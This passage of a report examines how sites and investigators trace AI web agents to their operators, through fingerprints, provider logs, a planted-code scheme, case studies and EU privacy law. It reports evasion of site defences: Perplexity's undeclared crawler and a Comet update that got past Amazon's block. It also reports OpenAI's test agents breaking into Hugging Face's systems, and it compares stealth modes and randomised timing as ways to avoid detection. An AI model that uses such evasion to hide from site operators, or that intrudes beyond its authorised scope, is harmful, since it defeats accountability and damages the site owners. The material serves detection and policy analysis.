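For these reasons, a fingerprint should not be treated as proof, but it can still be a good start to an investigation. Chocron and colleagues say that investigators can already solve individual cases by combining platform records, server logs, payment trails and legal process. Investigators lack a quick way to do this for large numbers of incidents. When a fingerprint identifies the product, the airline knows which company to ask, even if only a court can make that company answer.

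Linking visits makes the question more precise. Suppose a provider has five million customers, and each has a 1% chance of using an agent in any given ten minutes. If the airline reports one visit, about 50,000 other customers will have been active at the time. If it reports four visits by the same visitor, the number of others who were active on all four occasions is about

5,000,000 × 0.01⁴ = 0.05

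and the provider can probably find the right account. In reality many customers may schedule their agents for the same hour, so the provider would need more visits than this or better information about each one. The four visits must also belong to one operator. If one was somebody else's, the right customer will probably be missing from the results. This is where a distinctive self-hosted setup helps most, because its fingerprint can show which visits belong together. Customers of a cloud agent share theirs, so the airline would have to group the visits by something else, such as the seats they held.

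Chocron and colleagues propose a more direct way to link a visit to an account. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a unique marker where the agent will read it. On the airline's site, this could be a reference code next to the held seat. The agent sends the page to its model, so the code ends up in the model provider's log. The provider then searches log entries from the few minutes around the visit for the code and finds the account. This works for local and self-hosted agents as well as cloud ones, as long as a provider hosts the model. Unlike a cloud browser's fingerprint, a fresh code is not shared with other customers.

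The code nearly always turned up in tests with operators who weren't trying to hide, but a dishonest operator could have another program rewrite each page before the model saw it. For such cases, the researchers replace the code with a combination of ordinary features that survive rewriting, such as a message's tone and style, but this brings back the problem of chance matches. In one test with synthetic conversations, the search looked for nine features and accepted any conversation that had at least six. It found 79% of the marked conversations and wrongly accepted 0.2% of the others. At that rate, a search of 100,000 active sessions would wrongly accept about 200. The provider would get a shortlist, which Chocron and colleagues want someone to review before anyone takes action.

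### A match with a known suspect

A fingerprint is most convincing when other evidence has already reduced the number of candidates. Say the provider's records and a payment trail lead to a firm with ten computers, one of which must have made the visits. The nine others would produce an average of 9/50,000 chance matches, so a match on one computer is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The same fingerprint was right 2% of the time among two million browsers. However, the calculation for the firm assumes that its computers have unrelated setups, and ten identical laptops may have identical fingerprints.

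Someone could also have copied the fingerprint, so a match alone doesn't identify the operator. Investigators would look for records that an imitator could not easily have produced, such as the harness's logs on the firm's computer or the provider's list of instructions from the firm's account.

A mismatch can be useful too. Fingerprints change, so a different browser version means little after a month. But if the fingerprints from the visits show one make of graphics chip and every computer the firm owns has another, either someone altered the reported values or the investigators have the wrong firm.

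## How have agents been traced to their operators so far?

The airline does not know who sent its visitor, whereas most companies that have complained publicly about agents already suspected a particular firm. Their main difficulty was proving that the firm's software was responsible, or holding the firm accountable.

### A crawler on sites that nobody knew about

In 2025, several Cloudflare customers complained that Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, could still access their pages after they had tried to keep it out. They had disallowed its crawlers in robots.txt, a file in which a site lists what bots may visit, and had also blocked the two crawlers that Perplexity declares by name.

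In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), Cloudflare reports that it bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, barred all bots from them, and asked Perplexity what they contained. Perplexity answered in detail, which is strong evidence that it had obtained the pages, either directly or through a supplier. This evidence doesn't depend on a fingerprint.

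When Cloudflare blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, it saw requests from a visitor that claimed to be Chrome on a Mac. The visitor used addresses outside Perplexity's published list and kept changing addresses and networks. Cloudflare says it fingerprinted this visitor with "a combination of machine learning and network signals", but doesn't list the signals. It counted 3 to 6 million such requests a day across tens of thousands of sites, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared crawler. It then took Perplexity off its list of verified bots and started blocking the undeclared crawler for customers who used its rule against AI bots.

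Perplexity disputed the count. According to PC Gamer, it said that Cloudflare had either wanted publicity or misattributed traffic from BrowserBase, a company that rents out cloud browsers. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, which is less than 1.5% of Cloudflare's lower figure. If Perplexity is right, the rest of the requests came from BrowserBase's other customers, and Cloudflare mistook a shared cloud browser's fingerprint for that of one company.

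Perplexity's explanation fits the test results, because a rented browser could well have claimed to be Chrome and used an unlisted address. The two companies would then disagree mainly about scale. The test shows that Perplexity got the contents of a few sites, but the accuracy of the figure of millions depends on how many other BrowserBase customers had the same fingerprint. BrowserBase's customer records could probably settle the question.

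There is also some doubt about who the operator was. Perplexity's *Agents or Bots* (2025) contrasts AI assistants with the older bots that indexed sites and checked links. If an assistant's visit counts as the act of the user who asked the question, Cloudflare was the operator behind the visits to the test sites, because its staff had typed the questions.

### Comet in Amazon's shop

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began in November 2024 with a feature called "Buy with Pro". In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) writes that the feature placed customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Kaba doesn't explain how Amazon discovered the accounts, but the accounts themselves linked the orders to Perplexity, which agreed to stop.

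Perplexity's Comet browser was harder to deal with, because its agent shops from the customer's own browser and account. Comet came out on 9 July 2025, and by 4 August Amazon had detected the agent and contacted Perplexity. Comet sent the same user-agent string as Chrome, so Amazon couldn't look for its name. Amazon says in its complaint, quoted by PPC Land, that its engineers spent a good deal of time studying traffic and browser records to distinguish the agent's "browser fingerprint" from ordinary customers' activity.

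Amazon may have used differences like those Wang and colleagues later measured, such as Comet's larger text measurements on a Mac and its extra font on Windows. It could also have installed Comet and recorded what its own servers received, much as the researchers did.

On 19 August Amazon set up a barrier against the agent. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes this as blocking Comet's digital fingerprint. Within 24 hours Perplexity had released a new version that got past the barrier. Kaba writes that Amazon then had to trace the agent again and rebuild its defences.

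This account is mostly Amazon's, and the two companies disagreed about what Comet was. Amazon says that a Perplexity executive denied in August that Comet was "agentic". But when Amazon sued on 4 November, Perplexity replied publicly that Comet's users could ask its assistant to find and buy things on Amazon while logged in to their accounts. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Perplexity had also declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

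By this report's definition, the operators were the customers who told Comet to shop. Amazon already had their names because they were logged in. It needed the fingerprint to tell the agent's clicks from the customer's. It seems not to have managed this in every case, since it asked the court to make Perplexity identify every Amazon account accessed through Comet. Lawyers may request such a list routinely, but Amazon would have less use for it if its own detection were complete.

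### The court's answer: the customer

In court, nobody needed to establish which product had visited Amazon. The dispute was over whether Perplexity had to answer for the visits.

In March 2026, a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that restricted Comet while the case went on (Ticong, 2026, *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). On 4 August, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the order. To be liable under the main US anti-hacking law, a defendant must have "accessed" a computer. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the panel found that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the help of Perplexity's agent. The court said the agent could not have accessed them itself because it is "a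 tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the panel's statement that it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents and had not decided whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. The court also noted that Amazon could still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the legal scholar Eric Goldman reads the opinion as an invitation to examine what the provider does to help its users. A provider that does too much could become the responsible party, although the court did not clearly define how much is too much.

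A browser fingerprint doesn't include this kind of evidence. It describes the customer's browser, but Comet's assistant also relies on instructions from Perplexity's servers, and only Perplexity can see everything those servers do.

Amazon's case against Perplexity now focuses on Perplexity's servers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the appeals court rejected Amazon's next attempt to stop Comet. The court did not decide the whole case, which it had sent back to the lower court. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

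### Amazon blocks Muse

Amazon had by then started blocking another shopping agent, Meta's Muse. It had asked Meta to stop Muse from shopping on Amazon, but Meta declined. From the evening of 20 September 2026, people who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent was breaking the conditions they had agreed to as customers.

Amazon told reporters that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, so it must have recognised the agent some other way. That could have been by a browser fingerprint, a network address or Muse's behaviour, but the objections Constantin reports don't show which. Meta had announced Muse that month, so Amazon at least knew what to look for.

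The message went to Amazon's own customers and referred to their contract with Amazon. This applies the distinction in the Comet ruling in practice. Amazon can recognise and block the product, and address the person who sent it, without having to identify that person from a fingerprint.

### An unknown attacker at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is the only one of these cases in which the victim started without a suspect. But much of an intrusion can take place outside a browser, so there may have been little or no browser fingerprint to collect.

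Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model carried out the attack on Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity abilities at the time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported an intrusion by an autonomous agent system. The company had analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI tools and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible.

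Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, sets out what happened next:

- **16 July:** OpenAI got in touch with Hugging Face after the disclosure, apparently to ask whether it was among those affected.
- **19 July:** OpenAI found signs of an attack on its own internal systems and linked them to its cybersecurity tests. It started cancelling the login credentials involved.
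- **20 July:** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials during its investigation and asked the company to help cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the breach of Hugging Face's systems, five days after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. No one made the connection until 11 days after the attack began.

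The credentials worked well because both companies had a record of them. A credential is normally unique, so the match was unlikely to be a coincidence. Chocron and colleagues' proposal to place a unique code where an agent will read it works in a similar way, though here nobody had planned to use the credentials for tracing. A browser fingerprint shared by thousands of machines would have been much weaker evidence.

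OpenAI's records established who was responsible, but OpenAI had to look for the evidence and disclose it. Tracing the agents was also unusually simple because OpenAI had trained the models and was running the tests itself, so identifying the provider also identified the operator. If a customer had run the agents, OpenAI would still have had to find the account and the person behind it.

OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's later account of the incident, Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 July, Hugging Face corrected what it had said about outside parties, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The maintainers of a testing project called ExploitGym had not taken part in OpenAI's deployment. An unknown third party had set up other test software and labelled it "CyberGym", after an existing project. The label, like a false user-agent string, was misleading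 evidence of who had deployed the software, and OpenAI's admission did not identify that party.

OpenAI's incident report concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. The company also plans to centralise its response to incidents. Both could shorten the delay next time, if the company applies the safeguards to its internal tests.

### How far the fingerprint went

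| Case | Source named | Time taken | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy with Pro, 2024 | Perplexity | not stated | Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed |
| Comet, 2025 | Perplexity's product, in the hands of Amazon's customers | under four weeks from launch | fingerprint for the product, login for the customer |
| Undeclared crawler, 2025 | Perplexity, which disputes most of the traffic | not stated | answers about unknown sites, then a fingerprint |
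| Muse, 2026 | Meta's product, in the hands of Amazon's customers | within the month of its launch | not stated; login for the customer |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI | 11 days from the start of the attack | credentials in OpenAI's records, then an admission |

In these cases, no one traced an anonymous visit to an operator through a fingerprint. Fingerprinting helped most in the Comet case, where it distinguished the agent from people using Chrome, but Amazon was choosing among a small number of known products.

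Amazon could also look up the customer in its own records. The airline might be able to do the same if it required people to log in before holding a seat. It would then not need a fingerprint to link a browser to an account, though a dishonest operator could still open an account under a false name.

None of the names in the table came from court discovery, in which one side has to hand over evidence to the other. Amazon's request for a list of the accounts Comet had accessed is the closest any of these companies came to using a court to find individual operators.

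These cases probably make tracing look easier than it is. Perplexity, Meta and OpenAI are well-known companies with products to defend and business addresses where they can be contacted. Someone who runs an open-source agent on a rented server may have neither. A site that never finds that person has nobody to sue and little reason to publicise the failure.

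## Would randomisation stop agents being traced?

An operator who wants to avoid being traced could run the agent in a browser like Brave, which adds noise to its fingerprint. This would make it harder for the airline to link one night's visit to the next. It would do much less to hide that the visitor is an agent, or which agent it is, and it wouldn't affect the records that connect an agent to a customer.

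### What the noise changes

When Venugopalan and colleagues tested Brave, it altered six traits: canvas, audio, plug-ins, device memory, number of processor cores and screen resolution. A script reads all of these from the browser, but much of the evidence about an agent comes from elsewhere:

| Evidence | Does browser noise change it? | What it mainly helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Canvas, audio, some hardware values | yes | whether this browser has visited before |
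| TLS fingerprint, HTTP/2 settings | no | which software or host is connecting |
| Network address | no | which network the visit came from, and whether it is a familiar one |
| Typing, scrolling, pointer movement | no | whether the visitor is an agent, and which product |
| Choice and timing of actions | no | which model is in control |
| Cookies and logins | no | whether this browser has visited before, and sometimes whose it is |
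| Provider's account records | no | who the operator is |

Software can randomise the connection too, but a site may be able to undo that. Chrome already shuffles the list of optional TLS extensions it sends when it opens an encrypted connection. As Kang and colleagues explain, JA4, a newer kind of TLS fingerprint, sorts the list first, so the shuffling doesn't change the fingerprint.

One experiment gives an idea of how much each layer contributes. Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues, in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, built ten test sites, nine of them with some protection against bots. In early 2026 they made 1,449 visits with six web agents, several simpler tools and, for comparison, their own hands. They then trained a classifier to name the source of a visit:

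| Traits used | F1 |
|---|---|
| TLS fingerprint | 0.42 |
| Network address and its owner | 0.54 |
| Address and TLS fingerprint | 0.79 |
| Browser | 0.93 |
| All of these | 0.99 |

The browser traits did best, but privacy browsers don't usually randomise some of the most useful ones, such as how the browser responds when a script requests permission to use sensors or send notifications. Canvas noise could not have lowered the score, because the researchers didn't collect canvas fingerprints. Even if noise had made every browser trait useless, the address and TLS fingerprint would still have given a score of 0.79.

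The researchers ran all the local agents on the same two Linux computers they used for their own visits. The classifier therefore couldn't tell agents from people, or one local agent from another, just by recognising a machine. It also wasn't tested on agents running on computers that weren't in its training data.

### Would the visitor still look like an agent?

Some agents have a "stealth" mode that alters the browser to make it look less automated. Fayolle and colleagues tried two products with and without theirs. One was the cloud version of Browser Use. The other was Crawl4AI, an open-source crawler that uses a language model but is closer to a scripted bot than the other five agents. The table shows the results for three defences that mostly judge visitors without giving them a puzzle:

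| Agent and mode | Google's reCAPTCHA v3 | Cloudflare's Turnstile | Cloudflare's free bot blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl4AI, normal | passed | passed | failed |
| Crawl4AI, stealth | failed | failed | passed |
| Crawl4AI, "undetected browser" | failed | passed | passed |
| Browser Use cloud, normal | passed | passed | passed |
| Browser Use cloud, stealth | failed | passed | failed |

All three stealth settings failed reCAPTCHA, which both products passed in normal mode. But Crawl4AI's stealth settings got past the Cloudflare blocking that had stopped its normal mode. The paper's conclusion that stealth features "often" make agents easier to detect is fair.

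The two products failed for different reasons. Crawl4AI's user-agent string gave an old browser version that conflicted with the real one, which a script could read. In stealth mode, Crawl4AI also reported a non-standard value for a notification setting and visits through links from sites it had never visited.

Browser Use probably failed because of its IP addresses. In stealth mode, 98% of its visits came from addresses that a reputation service listed as belonging to hosting companies and as sources of abuse, compared with 2% in normal cloud mode. The browser itself looked much the same in both modes, and the classifier often confused them. Browser Use's failures are therefore weak evidence about the effect of altering a browser.

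Two local agents, Claude for Chrome and OpenClaw, passed every defence when they used the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can also control other programs on its owner's computer. Neither agent advertises a stealth mode, although OpenClaw's source code mentions reducing the signs of automation. Both ran in ordinary Chrome from a university network, and the researchers' own browsers also produced the agents' most common TLS fingerprints. In these tests, a normal browser with a reputable IP address avoided detection better than a disguised browser. However, passing a commercial defence did not make the agents undetectable, because Fayolle and colleagues could still recognise both with their own classifier.

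Larger-scale evidence comes from conventional bots. In autumn 2023, Venugopalan and colleagues bought traffic from 20 services that promised realistic visitors, and received 507,080 requests. Many of the bots had altered their fingerprints, often badly. The supposed iPhones reported 83 different screen resolutions, though real iPhones had only 12. One service sold visits from Europe. Nearly all of its network addresses were European, but only 56% of its browsers reported a European time zone.

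The researchers turned such contradictions into rules and added them to two commercial detectors:

| Detector | Bots caught alone | Bots caught with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| DataDome | 55.4% | 76.9% |
| BotD | 47.1% | 70.9% |

False values exposed many of these bots. But each detector missed about half of the traffic without the rules and roughly a quarter with them. A badly disguised bot could therefore still get past a detector that didn't check for the right contradiction, and better disguises would leave fewer contradictions. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) has begun testing defences against evasion coordinated across several layers, and the results for today's stealth modes may not hold in future.

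Venugopalan and colleagues also explain why noise works better against tracking than against detection. A tracker has to match a visit to an earlier one, so changing any trait makes this harder, even if the others stay the same. A detector only has to find one trait that gives the visitor away. An agent in Brave could have a new canvas fingerprint every night and still be detected because it types with five milliseconds between keys.

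### Would the site know which product or model it was?

Browser noise doesn't change how a harness fills in a form, so the typing and scrolling patterns that distinguished the products in earlier experiments would remain. A more serious defence would randomise or standardise the behaviour itself. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether either approach would stop a site from identifying the model.

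The researchers first added a random pause before each action. A classifier trained on normal sessions became much less accurate as the pauses got longer. But when they retrained it on sessions with pauses, it recovered most of its accuracy on all four sets of tasks.

The retrained classifier relied more on what the models did. The useful traits included how widely their clicks spread over the screen, what share of the clicks landed on links, and how often they pressed keys such as Enter and Tab rather than letters. Some of the timing survived too. If a model's own pauses and the added ones are independent, their variances add up:

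variance observed = variance of the model's pauses + variance of the added pauses

Suppose the pauses of one model have a standard deviation of 1 second and those of another have a standard deviation of 4 seconds. Adding a random delay of between 0 and 5 seconds, which has a standard deviation of about 1.4, would raise these to 1.8 and 4.3 seconds. The site would need to record more actions to tell the models apart, but the difference would remain.

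For the second test, the researchers told four models to follow a fixed procedure in a shopping task. The models had to start with one short search, look at the results in order, check each requirement on the product page, avoid going back unnecessarily, and stop after choosing the best match. All four ran in Browser Use:

| Sessions used for training | F1, normal instructions | F1, fixed procedure |
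|---|---|---|
| Normal instructions | 0.917 | 0.443 |
| Fixed procedure | – | 0.955 |
| Half of each | 0.889 | 0.910 |

Guessing among four models would score about 0.25, so even the classifier that had never seen the procedure kept some of its ability to tell them apart. After retraining, it did slightly better than it had on normal sessions. Perhaps the procedure removed a lot of the variation between shopping trips, which made each model's remaining patterns of behaviour easier to detect.

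This defence also depends on the models following their instructions. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test a harness that forced every model to click in the same places at the same pace. Such uniformity might hide the model better than randomisation does, but the harness would be just as recognisable.

Retraining needs examples of the altered behaviour, labelled with the right model. The airline could get these for a popular product by running it. It could not easily get them for one operator's private instructions, so its score there might stay closer to 0.44. But if an operator's agent behaves unlike any other, and in the same way from night to night, that behaviour could help the airline link the visits. Nobody appears to have tested this.

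### Would the site know it was the same visitor?

The failures of stealth modes don't mean that agents are easy to trace, as the cloud version of Browser Use shows. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, its normal mode connected through 35 networks, many of them apparently home internet connections used as relays. Each session started without old cookies, and the reported number of processor cores ranged from 2 to 64. Yet 98% of its connections had the same TLS fingerprint, which no other product in the study shared.

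The airline could therefore recognise Browser Use every night without knowing whether it was dealing with the same customer. This is an inference from the traits, which the experiment couldn't test because one research team launched all the visits. But Lugoloobi and colleagues also started a fresh browser for every session and could still identify the model fairly well. A new environment can remove the link to earlier visits without making the agent harder to recognise.

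A site can still link a browser's visits after its fingerprint changes if the browser keeps a more durable identifier, such as a cookie. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT Agent, Skyvern and OpenClaw kept their cookies from one session to the next.

In that situation, noise can even do harm. Venugopalan and colleagues found that Brave sometimes broke their rules because the same cookie appeared with a different number of processor cores or a different amount of memory, which shouldn't happen on a real machine. The cookie had already linked the visits, so the noise only made the browser look suspicious. An unchanged network address causes similar trouble for anyone who runs an agent at home or on a rented server. Fingerprint Pro recognised Brave when it returned from a familiar address.

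A visitor's behaviour may also link the visits. Kang and colleagues describe a study by Crichton and colleagues of the browsing habits of more than 150,000 people, which found that they lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a new session. Those people chose what to click, whereas an agent's clicks come from its harness and model, so its operator's habits would show mainly in the tasks, such as which routes the seats are on.

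### Would the operator's name stay hidden?

Randomisation helps most here if the operator uses a local agent and once bought a ticket in the same browser. The airline might otherwise match the agent's fingerprint to the one it stored with the purchase, but it probably couldn't if the fingerprint were randomised and the agent also had new cookies and a new IP address. A customer of a cloud agent gains much less, because the fingerprint already describes the provider's machine.

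The provider's logs still show which account used the agent, but the right session is harder to find there if noise stops the airline from linking several visits. The unique code that Chocron and colleagues propose putting on the page would still work, because noise in the browser doesn't change what the agent reads.

Stanley's *Bot Forensics* describes a test site that attracts bots from security companies looking for fraudulent pages. According to Stanley, the measures these bots take to avoid detection often reveal which company runs them. One bot from Microsoft contained the real names of some of its developers. Others revealed details of the group of servers they ran on, and bots that share a group probably belong to the same company.

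Stanley sells audits of such bots and doesn't give an error rate. The site's visitors are also unusual: it sees fewer than 50 distinct bots, many of which seem to have been built by the company that runs them. Recognising such a bot comes close to identifying its operator. That isn't true of a product with millions of customers, but it may be true of an agent that someone runs on their own server with a homemade combination of disguises. The disguise could be more distinctive than the browser underneath, as with the rare privacy extensions that made their users unique.

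### Three kinds of operator

Imagine that the seats were held by an agent belonging to one of three people.

The first person isn't hiding and uses Claude for Chrome in their everyday browser. The airline can probably link the visits by cookie and may know the person's name from an earlier purchase. It might not notice that they are using an agent, since this was one of the two agents that got past every defence. The airline would know if the product identified itself as an agent, but Wang and colleagues point out that this is voluntary.

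The second person runs a local agent in Brave only because they dislike advertising. At home, their network address could be enough to link the visits. If they used a VPN and cleared their cookies, linking the visits would be much harder. The agent's typing would still reveal that it was an agent, and if this person logged in to the airline's site, the name on the account would identify them despite the noise Brave adds.

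The third person wants to avoid being caught, and uses a new environment and a new address each time. The airline may well easily spot and block each bot, but have no good way to tell that they all belong to the same person. To identify that person, it would need records from a hosting company, a payment firm or a model provider, or a mistake like the ones Stanley describes.

Adding noise to the browser fingerprint probably makes the most difference for the second person, who wasn't trying to avoid responsibility. For tracing the third person, the network address, cookies and accounts matter more than the canvas fingerprint.

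### People who look like agents

Adding noise to a fingerprint can make a person look like an agent, even if it fails to hide real agents. When Venugopalan and colleagues visited their own site with privacy browsers, DataDome started treating Brave as a bot after about ten requests from each device. Its overall false-positive rate for Brave was 41%, and would presumably have been higher if the researchers had sent more requests. DataDome flagged every request from Tor Browser. The researchers' own rules did the same, because the time zone that Tor Browser reports did not match the location of its network address. BotD flagged neither browser, but it had also missed more of the real bots.

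The rules did better with ordinary visitors, wrongly flagging 3.2% of 2,206 requests from students, or about 70. The researchers think some of the students had been experimenting with tools that fake the user-agent string.

Castle, a company that sells bot detection, describes other ways that privacy tools can make people look like bots. An ad blocker may stop the detection script from loading, so the browser appears not to run scripts at all, like a very simple bot. LibreWolf, a version of Firefox with stronger privacy settings, reported an Icelandic time zone on a computer in France. People who use a VPN share network addresses with strangers, some of whom run bots. If a company labels these people as bots and trains its next detector on those labels, the new detector will treat privacy tools as a sign of automation.

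It's hard to say how many people this affects. *ReporTor* (2026) collected 119 reports of problems from users of Tor Browser. About 5% of the reports mentioned Google's warning about unusual traffic, and 14% involved CAPTCHAs, inaccessible pages or both. These figures don't measure how often the problems occur across all visits. According to Mozilla's *Firefox’s CAPTCHA Detection*, Firefox can count the CAPTCHAs its users see, so that Mozilla can check whether a new privacy feature leads to more of them.

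DataDome, a detection company, wrote in 2025 that Apple, Mozilla and Brave were closing off the browser features that it and its competitors had used to find inconsistencies. Detectors have less to compare when normal browsers reveal less.

Venugopalan and colleagues suggest that sites give suspicious visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them, and store the result in a cookie so that people don't have to solve one each time. This is gentler than blocking, but many privacy-conscious users delete their cookies, and if they keep this one, the site can use it to recognise them. Agents may also pass the test. In Fayolle and colleagues' experiment, Claude for Chrome, OpenClaw and ChatGPT Agent all solved a visible CAPTCHA, although Claude for Chrome also refused to try 20 times.

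A site could instead decide to trust Brave users. Venugopalan and colleagues argue that bot services couldn't exploit this, because they want to fake their device type and location, which Brave doesn't alter. But an agent that holds airline seats doesn't need to fake either. It could use Brave unmodified, and the airline would have to look at how it types and clicks to tell it from human Brave users.

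## What do European and British privacy laws allow?

If the airline serves customers in the European Union, its fingerprinting must comply with two laws. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, often called the cookie law, governs whether the site may read traits from a visitor's device. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs whether the airline may keep and use those traits, if they count as personal data. Even if the airline has a good reason under the GDPR to use the traits, it still needs any consent the directive requires. The UK has its own versions of both laws and has recently changed them.

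### Reading traits from a device

Article 5(3) prohibits storing information on a user's device, or reading information already there, without the user's consent. It exempts access whose sole purpose is to transmit a communication and access that is "strictly necessary" to provide an online service that the user explicitly requested.

The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of European privacy regulators, confirmed in *Opinion 9/2014 on the application of Directive 2002/58/EC to device fingerprinting* (2014) that this rule applies to fingerprinting as well as cookies. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), covered the technical side in more detail in *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023). The guidelines began as a draft for consultation, and a revised version followed in October 2024 with minimal changes, according to Mondaq's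 *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023).

The EDPB stresses that Article 5(3) protects "information", whether or not it is personal data. Under the rule, the device counts as part of the user's private sphere, so a site can violate the rule without learning anything about the user's identity.

The EDPB considers the rule clearly applicable when a site sends a script that tells the browser to return certain values. The rule applies whether the user, the manufacturer or a program put the information on the device. It therefore covers a canvas fingerprint, even though the picture didn't exist until the script asked for it. Hashing the picture on the visitor's machine makes no difference, because the site still receives something derived from it. The rule would not apply to a script that used the picture only inside the browser and sent nothing back.

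### What a browser sends anyway

Headers and TLS settings are harder to classify, because the browser sends them to every site it visits. The airline could argue that it only examines what the browser sends and reads nothing from the device.

The EDPB partly rejects this argument. It says Article 5(3) can apply even if the party that receives the information isn't the one that told the device to send it, and that the "abuse" of headers for fingerprinting can bring the article into play. A site can presumably read the language header to choose between French and German without consent, but may need consent to use the same header to recognise a visitor. However, the EDPB's wording is tentative, and it doesn't mention TLS fingerprints.

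The Working Party had already listed the order of headers and variations in network software among the data that can form a fingerprint. It also took the view that a site needs consent if any part of a fingerprint involves reading the device, even if other parts do not. So the airline would gain little by pointing out that half of the traits it used came from headers.

According to the EDPB, whether the rule covers an IP address depends on where the address originates. The rule covers a fixed address from a home router, but may not cover one that an internet provider shares among many customers. A site has to comply unless it can rule out that the address is a fixed one from a home router.

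These are regulators' opinions, and the courts may disagree. In a message to a W3C mailing list, Wenning (2024) read the revised guidelines as covering any collection of fingerprinting information, even the number of fonts, but said it was not yet clear whether the courts would accept this.

### Security uses that need no consent

The EDPB's guidelines leave the exceptions aside. The 2014 opinion applies them to six uses of a fingerprint:

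| Use | Consent needed? |
|---|---|
| Counting a site's own visitors | yes |
| Targeting advertisements | yes |
| Running a network, such as a Wi-Fi access point | no |
| Recognising a customer's device as a second proof of identity | yes |
| Protecting a service the user requested, for example against repeated failed logins | no |
| Fitting a page to the screen | no |

The two login examples show how narrow the security exception is. Watching for failed logins protects the user's account. Recognising the device at login also has a security purpose, but the Working Party didn't consider it strictly necessary and pointed to alternatives such as one-time passwords. By that standard, the services that accepted copied fingerprints in Lin and colleagues' tests would have needed consent to use fingerprints this way.

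The Working Party calls the exempt use "user centric security". The exemption doesn't cover the security of websites or third-party services that the user didn't explicitly request. The company can't use the data for anything else, and it must take technical and organisational steps to prevent such use. If a fingerprint has several purposes, each must qualify for an exception separately.

The seat holds fall somewhere between these examples. A visitor who wants to book a flight has requested the booking service, which is of little use if agents are holding all the seats. But checking for agents protects the airline's supply of seats rather than the visitor's account. The airline could also protect that supply by asking for a login or a deposit before holding a seat, which makes it harder to call fingerprinting strictly necessary.

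Asking for consent wouldn't solve the airline's problem, since an operator who wants to stay hidden can refuse. If the agent clicks "Accept", it isn't clear that anyone has consented. The GDPR requires consent to be an informed and unambiguous sign of a person's wishes, and the operator may never have seen the banner.

### When is a fingerprint personal data?

The GDPR applies to information about an identified or identifiable living person. Under Recital 26, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, such as singling the person out. The factors to consider include cost, time and the available technology. Under Recital 30, identifiers supplied by devices, such as IP addresses and cookie codes, can leave traces that help to profile and identify people. The recital doesn't mention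 fingerprints, but they can leave the same kind of traces.

The Court of Justice of the EU considered a closely related problem in *Breyer* (2016). Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal government websites that logged visitors' IP addresses. The addresses changed with each connection, and only the internet provider knew which customer had used each one. The court held that such an address is personal data for a website that has legal means of obtaining the provider's information. German law seemed to allow this, through the authorities, after a cyberattack. The address would not be personal data if identifying the visitor were illegal or took disproportionate time, money and work.

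A visit by a cloud agent is similar, because only the agent provider knows which customer it was for. Under *Breyer*, the airline's log entry may be personal data even if thousands of other customers share the fingerprint, as long as the airline has a realistic legal way to obtain the provider's records.

*EDPS v SRB* (2025) concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected from a bank's shareholders and creditors. The Board replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. The court held that such data may not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying the people, even though it is still personal data for the sender, which kept the key to the codes. But the sender's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on its own ability to identify them,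 not the recipient's.

The same record of an agent's visit could therefore be personal data for the provider but not for the airline. That changes if the airline sends the record to the provider to find the customer, because the provider can identify them. The airline would be unwise to treat its logs as anonymous if it plans to have customers identified from them.

### Relying on a legitimate interest

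Without consent, the airline's most likely legal ground under the GDPR is Article 6(1)(f), which allows a company to use personal data for a legitimate interest. The airline has to show that the interest is lawful and real, that using the data is necessary for it, and that the rights and interests of the people concerned don't outweigh that interest.

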